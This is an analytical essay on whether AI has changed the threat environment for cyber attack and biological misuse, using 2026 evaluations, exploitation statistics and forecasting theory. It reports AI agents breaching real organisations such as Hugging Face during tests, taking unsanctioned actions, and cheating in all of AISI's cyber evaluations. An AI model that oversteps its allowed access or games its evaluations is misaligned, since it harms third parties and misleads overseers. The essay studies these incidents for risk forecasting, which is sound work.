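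Analysts also classified the same events differently. Krepinevich considered the Gulf War a preview of a new revolution, while Metz and Kievit suggested that it might show superior training in the last phase of the armoured revolution of 1940. Hundley wrote that it was too soon to tell whether the changes of the 1990s were a true revolution, yet his examples of revolutions included the machine gun and the American use of stealth aircraft and precision weapons in 1991. According to the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?*, Biddle held that military thinkers had overestimated the effect of six inventions on war: the machine gun, dynamite, the naval torpedo, the airplane, strategic bombing and the atom bomb. His view of the machine gun doesn't necessarily contradict Hundley's, since an invention can change war a great deal and still fall short of what people expected.

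Gray quotes the historian Jeremy Black's complaint that "there are no agreed-upon criteria" for recognising a military revolution, and also sees a risk of circular reasoning. Analysts can be sure of a revolution only after a new way of fighting has succeeded in battle, and Krepinevich's definition already requires a large gain in effectiveness. New methods that lose don't count as revolutions, so the record will make new methods look better than they are.

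Still, people could recognise some revolutions without a war. Krepinevich points out that navies accepted the move from wood and sail to steel and turbines in peacetime. This was easier because anyone could test a ship's speed, armour and guns. Gray himself thinks the concept is useful if people apply it with reservations. The charge of hindsight is strongest when the result depends on how an opponent reacts, as does most of the harm that people fear from AI.

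### Five tests for threats

Forecasters have no agreed checklist for deciding whether a threat environment has changed. The five tests here are a synthesis of the military debate with the definition of a threat environment, and nobody has validated them as a set:

1. Can new kinds of actor attack?
2. Has the scarcest input changed?
3. Do standard defences fail when defenders work at their usual pace?
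4. Has the old relation between capability and incidents stopped predicting?
5. Does the change last once defenders adapt?

New attackers, a new scarcest input and failing defences are all reasons to expect the old forecasts to go wrong. Forecasters can confirm that the forecasts have gone wrong only from the record of incidents, and they need time to see whether the change lasts. A firm finding of regime change should therefore require at least one of the three reasons, a failed prediction, and evidence that the change has lasted. Before any harm has occurred, a forecaster can at best say that a regime change is likely.

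The tests also overlap. If AI makes expertise easy to obtain, the scarcest input changes and new attackers appear for the same reason, so the two results together are weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

#### New kinds of actor

In the 14th century, archers and pikemen became able to defeat knights, and they cost much less to equip and train. According to Krepinevich, this allowed tiny Flanders to field a larger army than France at Courtrai in 1302. Siege artillery later had the opposite effect, because only rich states could afford it. A regime change can therefore happen without new attackers, but their arrival is a strong sign of one.

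Completed attacks by people who lacked the training, money or backing that earlier attackers needed would be evidence of a changed threat environment. Before any such attack, the best evidence would be a controlled trial in which novices completed the whole task with AI and failed without it. More frequent attacks by experienced groups, or unfinished attempts by newcomers, would not meet this standard.

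Average success rates are misleading here. Suppose 200 skilled groups each make five attempts a year and succeed 10% of the time, producing 100 successful attacks. A new tool then enables 2,000 unskilled groups to attack, and they add 200 successes by also making five attempts each and succeeding 2% of the time. Successful attacks triple, while the average success rate falls from 10% to less than 3%.

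#### The scarcest input

The scarcest input limits the number of serious attacks. A competent archer needed years of training, while a musketeer needed little, though his unit needed a good deal of drill. Once muskets could pierce armour, an army's size no longer depended on how many men had spent years practising archery.

A forecaster can look for the same kind of shift in what attackers wait for and pay for. If a shortage of skilled hackers used to limit attacks, falling pay for their skills while attacks increased would be evidence of a shift. So would gangs having more ways into computer networks than they had time to use, or an experiment in which adding a skilled person to a team that already had the AI tool made little difference.

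The test is not met if AI speeds up a step that was not limiting attackers, such as finding written instructions when a lack of laboratory skill stops most of them. It is also not met if AI replaces some of the scarce input but a shortage of that input still limits attackers.

#### Standard defences at their usual pace

Until the 1420s, besieged cities usually surrendered because they ran out of supplies. After that, many more surrendered because artillery had ruined their defences. Their walls no longer delayed attackers for long enough, even though the defenders hadn't become careless.

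Some defences work only if defenders act before attackers do. Suppose companies take 30 days to install the fix for a newly published software flaw, and attackers take 60 days to turn the flaw into a working attack. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 40 days, companies that keep to their schedule are still safe, but if it cuts the time to 20 days, they are all exposed for ten days. Even if the attackers' time falls steadily, the defence fails only once that time drops below 30 days.

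To apply the test, a forecaster should compare careful defenders with careless ones. The test is passed if organisations that did everything normally expected of them suffer serious breaches far more often than before, and failed if nearly all the extra victims had skipped basic precautions. Biddle's account of the Gulf War motivates this comparison, because a new weapon may look unstoppable when its first victims were badly prepared.

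#### The old relation between capability and incidents

For this test, the forecaster writes down a model that predicts incidents from capability, the number of attackers and the state of defences. The model's past errors show how far its predictions normally miss. If incidents were far outside that range for several periods in a row, even with the correct capability scores in the model, that would be evidence for a pass. If incidents rose only as much as the model predicted, the test would not be passed, however large the rise.

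As with DES, the result depends on the forecasting model. A forecaster who applied the Second World War figure of three casualties per hundred rounds to Ukraine would have predicted less than half the actual number. One who expected the figure to keep rising would have come much closer. The first might call the change a revolution and the second a trend, so the model has to be one that a competent analyst would have used.

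Changes in reporting can make the threat environment appear to have changed when it hasn't. A new law requiring companies to disclose breaches might double the recorded number without any change in attacks. When incidents are rare, chance can have the same effect. If a model predicts an average of four incidents a year, random variation alone will produce eight or more in about one year in 20.

The test is almost useless for the rarest and worst harms. Suppose a certain kind of biological attack happens once every 50 years on average, and AI makes it ten times as frequent. There would be an 82% chance of no attack in the first year, and a 55% chance of none in the first three. A few years without an attack would therefore be very weak evidence that the regime had not changed, and forecasters would have to rely on the tests of attackers, inputs and defences.

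#### Persistence after defenders adapt

In June 2022 the United States gave Ukraine long-range rockets guided by GPS. By August 2023, according to Military Times, the Russians were routinely jamming the signals, which made the rockets much less accurate. A forecaster who had treated the rockets' early accuracy as permanent would have been wrong within about a year.

Gray argues that defenders eventually find a way to counter every revolution in warfare. Siege artillery began to defeat city walls in the 1420s. In the 16th century, engineers responded with lower, thicker walls, and capturing a fortress took months or years again. If a changed threat environment had to be permanent to count as lasting, even siege artillery would not qualify. But a forecaster in 1430 looking 20 years ahead should have assumed that artillery would keep its advantage.

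A change in the threat environment should count as a regime change if it outlasts both the forecast period and at least one full round of defensive upgrades. It would be evidence of such a change if serious attacks were still much easier or more frequent than the old model implied after defenders had widely adopted the known countermeasures, or if attacks returned to their old level only because defenders had to keep spending far more. A change does not qualify if a cheap fix makes the old model accurate again.

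### What developers' thresholds leave out

AI developers use their own criteria for dangerous capabilities to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels: High, for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for those that could open unprecedented ones. This is close to the distinction between a worse threat and a different one. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. The table paraphrases each definition and lists the tests closest to it.

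| Threshold | What the model can do | Closest tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Remove the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of practically important flaws | Scarcest input; partly standard defences |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general goal | Standard defences; scarcest input |
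| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Give people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | New attackers |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the whole production cycle without human help | Scarcest input; partly standard defences |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | New attackers |
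| Anthropic, CB-2 | Significantly help more capable groups to make and use novel weapons that could cause far greater damage | Partly standard defences |

The match is only approximate. A model that helps novices could bring in new attackers, but whether it does depends on how many novices want to attack and can get past its safeguards. The thresholds for novel weapons are relevant to standard defences only because existing vaccines, treatments or detectors might not work against something new. None of the thresholds measures whether incidents still follow the old relation, or whether a change would last once defenders adapt.

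The developers have a good reason for leaving these out. They can test a model before release, but they can't yet observe the attacks it will make possible, and a safeguard that began only after incidents had risen would come too late. A developer may also apply the safeguards as a precaution, before it knows whether the model has reached the threshold. This is sensible, but it makes an announcement of stronger safeguards weaker evidence of capability than confirmation that the model has reached the threshold.

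The thresholds describe only the model, so crossing one can be followed by very different threat environments. Suppose a model reaches High in cyber. If its developer gives it only to the people who maintain important software, they may fix thousands of flaws before attackers have anything comparable, and attacks could become harder. If thieves copy the model and publish it, attacks could become much easier, even though the test results would be the same.

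OpenAI's biological threshold compares each model with the tools of 2021. Once one widely available model has crossed the threshold, the tenth to cross it may add almost nothing to what attackers can already do.

The threat environment could also change without any model reaching a threshold. In the example with 2,000 unskilled groups, a tool that worked only 2% of the time tripled the number of successful attacks. A developer testing that tool against well-defended targets might reasonably conclude it was not very capable.

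## AI in cyber attack and biological misuse, judged by the criteria

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, most of them large technology companies. It considered the model's hacking ability so dangerous that it set up Project Glasswing, which offered these organisations up to $100 million in free use of the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and its launch led to no catastrophe.

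The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that test scores have stayed on trend, because a model can score far above trend while attacks continue much as before. The evidence on cyber attacks is good enough to examine test scores and actual attacks separately, but there is much less evidence on biological misuse.

### A jump in writing exploits

An attacker has to find a flaw in some software and then write a working exploit to take advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats these as separate skills. Epoch used a version of the method behind its general index to combine about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure exploit writing. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 scored about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

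Both intervals exclude zero, so both models were probably above trend. The size of the Mythos Preview lead is less certain, partly because the trend line covers little more than a year and a 7-month lead is about half that long.

Some of the early disagreement arose because testers used different versions of Mythos Preview. Several used an early internal Anthropic version that was very close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners received a much stronger version in April. Several of the first tests were also close to saturation, so they couldn't show the gap, which became visible on newer, harder tests. On one set of complete attack scenarios, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29% of runs, and Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, in 17%.

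Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, argued that Mythos Preview was near trend on a general index of AI capability. This is compatible with Epoch's finding. If cyber tests made up a tenth of a general index and the model was exactly on trend in everything else, a 7-month lead in cyber would put the overall score less than a month ahead, too little to distinguish from noise. Marcus's point is good evidence against a sudden advance in AI as a whole, but the narrower cyber index is more relevant to forecasting cyber attacks.

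Two months later Anthropic released Mythos 5, which it described as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. This pattern looks more like a single jump than the start of much faster growth, but two months is too short to be sure.

### Finding flaws, and paying to find them

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. No public test both measures this skill alone and still separates the best models, so Epoch counted the high-severity and critical flaws that 21 notable organisations reported. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

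The rise coincided with both the release of Mythos Preview and a surge in spending. Glasswing paid for a great deal of searching, and Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme, paid for more. If an organisation finds the same number of flaws per dollar as before and spends 3.6 times as much, it will report 3.6 times as many flaws even if the model hasn't improved. In practice it would probably need to spend more than that, because the easiest flaws are found first. Without the spending figures, we can't tell how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from more searching.

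The experience of curl, a widely used piece of networking software, allows a rough comparison between Mythos Preview and earlier AI tools. Curl's code is among the most heavily audited in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Glasswing. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in the code and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer said he saw "no evidence" that it found problems to a more advanced degree than the earlier tools. Epoch infers that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding flaws. Curl may also have few flaws left for any tool to find, in which case the result is weak evidence about less careful projects.

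The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large codebase, so this too is only modest evidence against a jump.

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research group IAPS, takes nearly the opposite view to Epoch's. Citing Anthropic's own assessments, it describes the discovery of unknown flaws as Mythos Preview's most significant advance. Opus 4.6 found over 500 flaws in open-source software in February, and Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious ones. But these totals, like Epoch's counts, depend on how much code the models searched and for how long. A better comparison would give both models the same code and budget, and count the flaws that experts confirm.

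Mythos Preview seems to waste less of defenders' time. It can often write an exploit for a suspected flaw, which shows that the flaw is real, and both curl's maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare noticed that it raised few false alarms. Where checking reports is the slowest part of the work, fewer false alarms could help defenders more than a longer list of suspected flaws.

### Doubling times that depend on a budget

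The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons for cyber tasks in much the same way as METR does for software. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, put the doubling time at roughly eight months, which means 2.8-fold growth in a year. In February 2026 AISI revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*).

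Part of the difference comes from the starting date. The first estimate used results from early 2023 onwards, while the second used only those since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. A later start also shortened METR's doubling times. The revised figure doesn't depend much on any one model, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single result is left out.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a similar change with its own tests and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. All these estimates predate Mythos Preview, so the evidence for a faster rate since 2024 doesn't depend on that model.

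Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's trends. AISI declined to say whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. AI Impacts' rule of switching to a faster trend after two surprising results in a row would favour a faster trend here. However, the two models came out within weeks of each other, so they are close to a single observation in time.

AISI's tests were too close to saturation to settle the question. Only six of the tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too once AISI lifted its limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

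The token limit also affects the trend. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over the years. AISI's *More compute, more capability* raised the limit to 50 million and found that the trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9. For the strongest models, the higher limit raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14, which is longer than any task in the set.

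Newer models make better use of a large token budget, so tests with a low token limit underestimate them by more than they do older models. For threat forecasting, the relevant budget is what an attacker can afford. As token prices fall, attackers can buy more tokens and complete longer tasks, even in a year without a new model.

As of late November 2026, AISI's website listed no newer doubling time. AISI reported in July that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, which makes the scores less certain. A rate change since 2024 is fairly well supported, but whether there was a second in 2026 is an open question.

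### Attack simulations with nobody on guard

AISI also runs simulated attacks on small company networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the early version of the model was the first to finish this attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

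The average number of steps completed rose by a little over a third, while the number of completed attacks rose from zero to three, as one would expect when an attack requires such a long chain of steps.

The April version completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation in 3 of 10. The rise from three successes to six on the first is limited evidence of improvement, because a model that succeeds half the time has about a one-in-six chance of succeeding three or fewer times in ten attempts. The second simulation is better evidence, since every other model had failed it on every attempt.

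These networks are easier targets than most real ones. The model starts with access to the network, no defenders respond, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. The early version of Mythos Preview failed to finish in seven out of ten attempts, so real defenders would also have had mistakes to catch. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but AISI couldn't say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

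AISI's simulations and many of its shorter tasks are also part of Epoch's cyber index, so a forecaster who treats the two sets of results as separate confirmations is counting some tests twice.

### From High to Critical, and the July breach

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level. OpenAI had first treated a model as High seven months earlier, in February, as a precaution. The February date is a poor starting point for measuring how quickly models moved from one level to the next, because it marks only when OpenAI could no longer rule out High.

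The Critical designation is firmer because OpenAI said the model had reached that level. But OpenAI limits the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

By then, models had already broken into real organisations. In July, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. AISI later disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

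These incidents reduce the doubt about undefended simulations, since the targets were real. They don't show how often such an attack would succeed, because nobody knows how many well-defended targets the agents would have failed to breach. The agents also used a leading developer's computing power. The credit rating agency Moody's noted that no attacker was publicly known to have run a comparable campaign at that scale, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*.

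Whether the incidents involved a new kind of actor depends on whether only people count as actors. No new group of people gained the ability to attack. But no person at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, so a forecast that assumed every attack begins with a human decision would have missed this one. AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Forecasters now have a reason to estimate attacks caused by accidents in AI testing separately from other attacks.

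### What attackers did in 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace at which researchers and companies disclose software flaws and attackers exploit them. Disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

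Google also rates how dangerous each flaw is. Dividing its totals by the number of months shows where the growth came from.

| Flaws that attackers exploited | Per month, 2025 | Per month, January to August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| All others | 8.3 | 8.3 |

The number of high-risk flaws quadrupled while the number of other flaws stayed the same, so the total rose by two-thirds. An analyst who looked only at the total would miss that the entire increase was in high-risk flaws.

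These figures allow a rough version of the test of whether old relations still predict incidents. Suppose a forecaster had assumed that attackers would keep exploiting the same share of disclosed flaws. If January's disclosures were typical of 2025, that share was about 0.21%, and the forecaster would have predicted just under 130 exploited flaws for January to August. The actual figure, 141, is well within ordinary variation, so the old relation held.

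The same assumption also gives too low a count for exploited high-risk flaws. Google counted 131 high-risk disclosures in January and 350 in August, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (2026). If monthly disclosures rose steadily in between, the old share predicts about 34 exploited flaws, but attackers exploited 75. Some of that gap may come from the ratings. If Google raises a flaw's rating once attackers start using it, more attacks will automatically produce more high-risk flaws. Google also cautions that monthly counts of exploited flaws are small, so one software maker's disclosure schedule or one large campaign can move them. The result is a reason to watch high-risk flaws closely in 2027, but it does not yet firmly show that the old relation has failed.

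Zero-days are flaws that attackers use before the software's maker can fix them. A rise in their use would be the clearest sign that AI had given attackers a new supply of such flaws. SiliconANGLE (2026) gives Google's yearly totals as 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, which is about 8 a month for 2025. The average rose to 11 a month in the first eight months of 2026, but August alone had 22. The other seven months averaged between 9 and 10, not far above the 2023 level.

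Most of the growth in 2026 came from flaws that software makers had already disclosed and fixed. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to turn published fixes into attacks more quickly. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that Google calls attacks on AI-discovered flaws an early indicator rather than an established trend. In one such case, an AI research agent found a flaw in remote-access software, and six groups of attackers were exploiting the flaw within a week of its disclosure.

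Security companies disagreed about how much AI contributed. Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) summarises Rapid7's study of July to September. AI played an operational part in 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked, and in the documented cases people still chose the targets. Rapid7's head of intelligence said that AI had greatly increased the discovery of flaws but that a matching rise in exploitation "hasn't materialized". The 8% figure could be too low, since victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI.

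In November, Google and its incident-response unit Mandiant reported the first attacks they had seen in which AI found flaws and exploited them with no human involved. The evidence came from a server the attacker had left open to the internet. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) quotes Google as saying that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", but that their speed and scale were new. In March, Mandiant had written that it did not consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches, as Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* notes.

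Rapid7's finding and Google's are compatible, because one operation can be the first to be fully automated while people still direct nearly all attacks. Like the tank attack at Cambrai, that operation may have come well before any regime change. The FBI's alert of 13 November suggests somewhat wider use of AI. The FBI warned that attackers had been using a free AI hacking kit since at least August against banks, government departments, hospitals, energy companies and others.

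### Patching was too slow before Mythos Preview

Companies defend themselves against known flaws mainly by installing fixes, or patches, before attackers strike.

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Median time to install patches, Data Breach Investigations Report | 43 days, up from 32 |
| Median time to patch flaws known to be under attack, Moody's | 87 days |
| IT service providers taking over three months to patch critical systems, EU survey | 45% |
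| Average time from disclosure to attack for serious flaws, Rapid7 | 3 days |

The first figure comes secondhand from The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*, and the EU survey appears in Zorz (2026), *EU cyber scores look healthy*. The measures cover different companies and periods. Moody's figure of 87 days, for example, uses data from February 2026, before Mythos Preview. Still, each patching time is many times longer than Rapid7's three days.

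Attackers were probably already ahead in 2025. IAPS cites an online tracker that put the average time from disclosure to attack at 2.3 years in 2018, 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. At 23 days, attackers were already faster than a typical company that took 43 days to patch, so they had passed the critical level before the jump in AI capability. Cutting the attackers' time from 23 days to 3 would double such a company's period of exposure from 20 days to 40, but it wouldn't be the point at which the defence stopped working.

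Part of the tracker's steep decline may not be real. Attackers have had eight years to exploit a flaw disclosed in 2018, but by April they had had only weeks to exploit one disclosed in March 2026. If the tracker groups flaws by disclosure date, its recent averages include only the quick attacks and will rise as slower ones occur. Forecasters could correct for this by counting only attacks that came within a fixed time of disclosure, such as 30 days, for every year.

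Attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, so a company that quickly patches the few under attack can take longer over the rest. None of these figures compares careful companies with careless ones, so they can't show that standard defences fail.

### What attackers pay for

The criminal market suggests which input is scarcest. Rapid7 monitored 63 underground posts between July and September, and 41 advertised access to company networks. Another 14 involved exploits, mostly for flaws that software makers had already disclosed. If criminals still pay mainly for network access, AI has not yet made it plentiful. However, the sample is small and doesn't include prices.

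Attackers have also begun to steal access to AI. In 2026 Mandiant responded to several cases in which attackers broke into a company's cloud account to run language models at its expense. Some victims lost over $100,000 in a day, and the worst cases reached $1 million. The thieves resell this access through underground shops. Moody's analysts think that high computing costs and restricted access to the best models currently limit large AI-driven campaigns, and that these limits are probably temporary. Together these are early signs that attackers are becoming limited less by skilled labour and more by computing power, but falling pay for skilled criminal hackers would be better evidence.

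It is also uncertain whether new people have begun to carry out serious attacks. IAPS describes a campaign in early 2026 in which a single attacker reportedly used AI against nine Mexican government organisations and took hundreds of millions of citizen records in under two months. That is a lot for one person, but it isn't clear how skilled the attacker was beforehand. Google found that suspected Chinese spies and financially motivated criminals were using AI attack tools, but both kinds of group were attacking companies long before language models existed.

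Epoch expects a "new regime of cybersecurity" if capabilities like those of Mythos Preview become widely available. That depends on how soon open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, catch up. AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. On complete attack simulations the lag was around seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, though that figure comes from fewer tests. Counting from April, a lag of four to seven months would put an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. But AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

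It is too early to know whether any change will outlast the defenders' response. Google noted that current AI attack tools give up stealth for speed, leaving traces that make them easier to catch, but it expects later versions to be stealthier. Defenders also face a temporary burden. When the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online, and security teams had to check each one.

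### Biological misuse: expert answers and novice hands

Models reached expert level on biology tests earlier than on cyber tasks. In AISI's tests, they first beat experts with PhDs on open-ended biology questions in early 2024, and by late 2025 they scored up to 60% higher than the experts' average of 38%. They began to write workable step-by-step laboratory protocols in late 2024. They also became up to 90% better than experts at giving advice when an experiment goes wrong.

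None of these tests requires hands-on laboratory work, and AISI cautions that knowledge alone falls far short of the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give. AISI describes progress on its biology questions as continuous, and nobody has measured a jump or a rate change in biology comparable to the cyber results.

AI developers have mostly acted as a precaution. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 before determining whether the model crossed the company's threshold, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology that July without definite evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups but had not crossed the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. These decisions show that developers took the risk seriously, but they are weak evidence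 that novices can do more than before.

The evidence on what novices can do is better. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for a virology experiment. The odds of producing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used AI as for those who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). An odds ratio is easy to mistake for a ratio of success rates, which would be smaller here. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the AI group's success rate would be 54%, or 2.7 times the internet group's rate.

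*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices did the laboratory work themselves, using either AI models from mid-2025 or no AI. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those without.

Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 in the AI group and five out of 76 in the other. One more success in the AI group would have made the counts equal. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's. The trial is therefore compatible with AI making novices much less successful, having no effect, or nearly tripling their chance of success.

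The trial was also too small to reliably detect changes that would matter. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. To detect a doubling four times out of five, the researchers would have needed about 640 people. The AI group did better on four of the five laboratory tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

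Even so, the trial makes it less plausible that a lack of written knowledge is the main obstacle. The models of mid-2025 could already write feasible protocols and answer questions better than experts, yet more than nine in ten people who used them failed. Together, the two experiments are consistent with a bottleneck in practical skill, where AI help improves the written instructions but most people still can't complete the lab work.

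Newer models might loosen that bottleneck. AI made more than a year of progress between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's general index, and no randomised laboratory trial has tested novices with a 2026 model. There is some reason to expect slower gains than in cyber. AISI found that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. A failed experiment gives slow feedback, and a novice may describe the result badly to the model. But this argument relies on tests of other skills, and repeating the trial with current models would be far more informative.

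The trial doesn't measure how much a model helps experts. A model that can't help a novice complete the lab work might still save a trained team months, which is the kind of help Anthropic attributed to Mythos 5. Serious biological attacks are too rare for the record of past attacks to provide the missing evidence.

### Verdicts

Neither domain meets the conditions for a firm finding of regime change. The case is stronger for cyber attack, which partly meets several criteria and where one relation may no longer hold. For biological misuse, there is too little data to judge most of the criteria.

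| Criterion | Cyber attack | Biological misuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jump | Yes in writing exploits, by about 7 months; unclear in finding flaws | None shown; AISI describes continuous progress |
| Rate change | Likely since 2024; a second change in 2026 is unsettled | Not measured |
| New kinds of actor | Partly: AI agents breached organisations during tests, but there is little evidence of newly able people | Not shown; the trial can't exclude a doubling of novices' success |
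| Scarcest input | Possibly starting to shift from skilled labour to computing power | No sign of a shift; practical skill still seems to stop most novices |
| Standard defences | Patching is too slow for the flaws attackers choose, but probably was before 2026; no data on careful defenders | No evidence either way |
| Old relation between capability and incidents | The share of disclosed flaws exploited held overall, but may have failed for high-risk flaws | Too few attacks to test |
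| Persistence after defenders adapt | Too early to judge | No established change to follow |

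## How people judge evidence of change

Two forecasters can look at the same mixed evidence on cyber attacks and disagree about whether the threat environment has changed. They may have good reasons to disagree, but experiments have also found that people make a consistent error when they judge such evidence.

*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) begins with two companies that misjudged a possible change. In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese chip makers moving resources to a manufacturing method based on X-rays. Xerox took this for a fundamental shift in the technology and committed significant resources of its own, but the shift didn't come. Schwinn, once the dominant American bicycle maker, made the opposite mistake in the late 1970s, when it dismissed mountain bikes as a fad.

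By October 1992, when Schwinn filed for bankruptcy protection, mountain bikes made up six in ten cycles sold in the United States, according to Deseret News' *Sluggish economy debts put brakes on Schwinn bicycle* (1992). The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the company's president blamed $75 million of debt, so Schwinn's misjudgement of mountain bikes was probably only one cause of the bankruptcy.

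Hindsight also makes both decisions look worse than they may have been. If the evidence in the late 1970s implied a 20% chance that mountain bikes would have lasting success, a manager who bet against them reasoned well and was unlucky. Judging the reasoning requires a standard for what the evidence supported at the time.

### Base rate and diagnosticity

Bayes' rule provides that standard. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something has happened divided by the chance that it hasn't. For the first signal of a possible change,

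*odds of a change after the signal = odds before the signal × diagnosticity*

The odds of a regime change before the signal come from the base rate, which is how often regimes change in a given period. The signal's diagnosticity is how much more likely the signal is if the regime has changed than if it has not.

Suppose regimes change in 2% of periods, and a signal has a diagnosticity of 1.5. The odds of a change start at 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.02, and the signal multiplies them by 1.5 to give 0.03, which is a probability of about 3%. If regimes change in 20% of periods and the signal has a diagnosticity of 9, the odds rise from 0.25 to 2.25, which is a probability of about 69%. A forecaster should therefore take the same headline much more seriously in the second setting than in the first.

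Later signals need one more step, because the regime has another chance to change before each of them. If *q* is the base rate, then

*new odds = (old odds + q) ÷ (1 − q) × diagnosticity*

A signal that favours the old regime divides by its diagnosticity instead.

### Two urns

Massey and Wu turned this into a game with two urns, one containing mostly red balls and the other mostly blue. A computer starts by drawing from the red urn, puts each ball back, and may switch permanently to the blue urn before any draw. The player sees only the colours of the drawn balls and has to judge whether the switch has happened.

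The table gives the correct answers in four settings. The last column uses an example from *Understanding under- and over-reaction* (Massey and Wu, 2003).

| Base rate of change | Diagnosticity | Chance of a switch after one blue ball | Chance of a switch after red, blue, blue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.5 | 3% | 10% |
| 2% | 9 | 16% | 67% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 27% | 63% |
| 20% | 9 | 69% | 97% |

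Massey and Wu predicted that people would react mainly to the balls and give too little weight to the base rate and diagnosticity. They call this *system neglect*, because the base rate and diagnosticity describe the system that produces the signals. Someone who ignored the system completely might answer 50% to "red, blue, blue" in every setting, which is 40 points too high in the first row and 47 points too low in the last.

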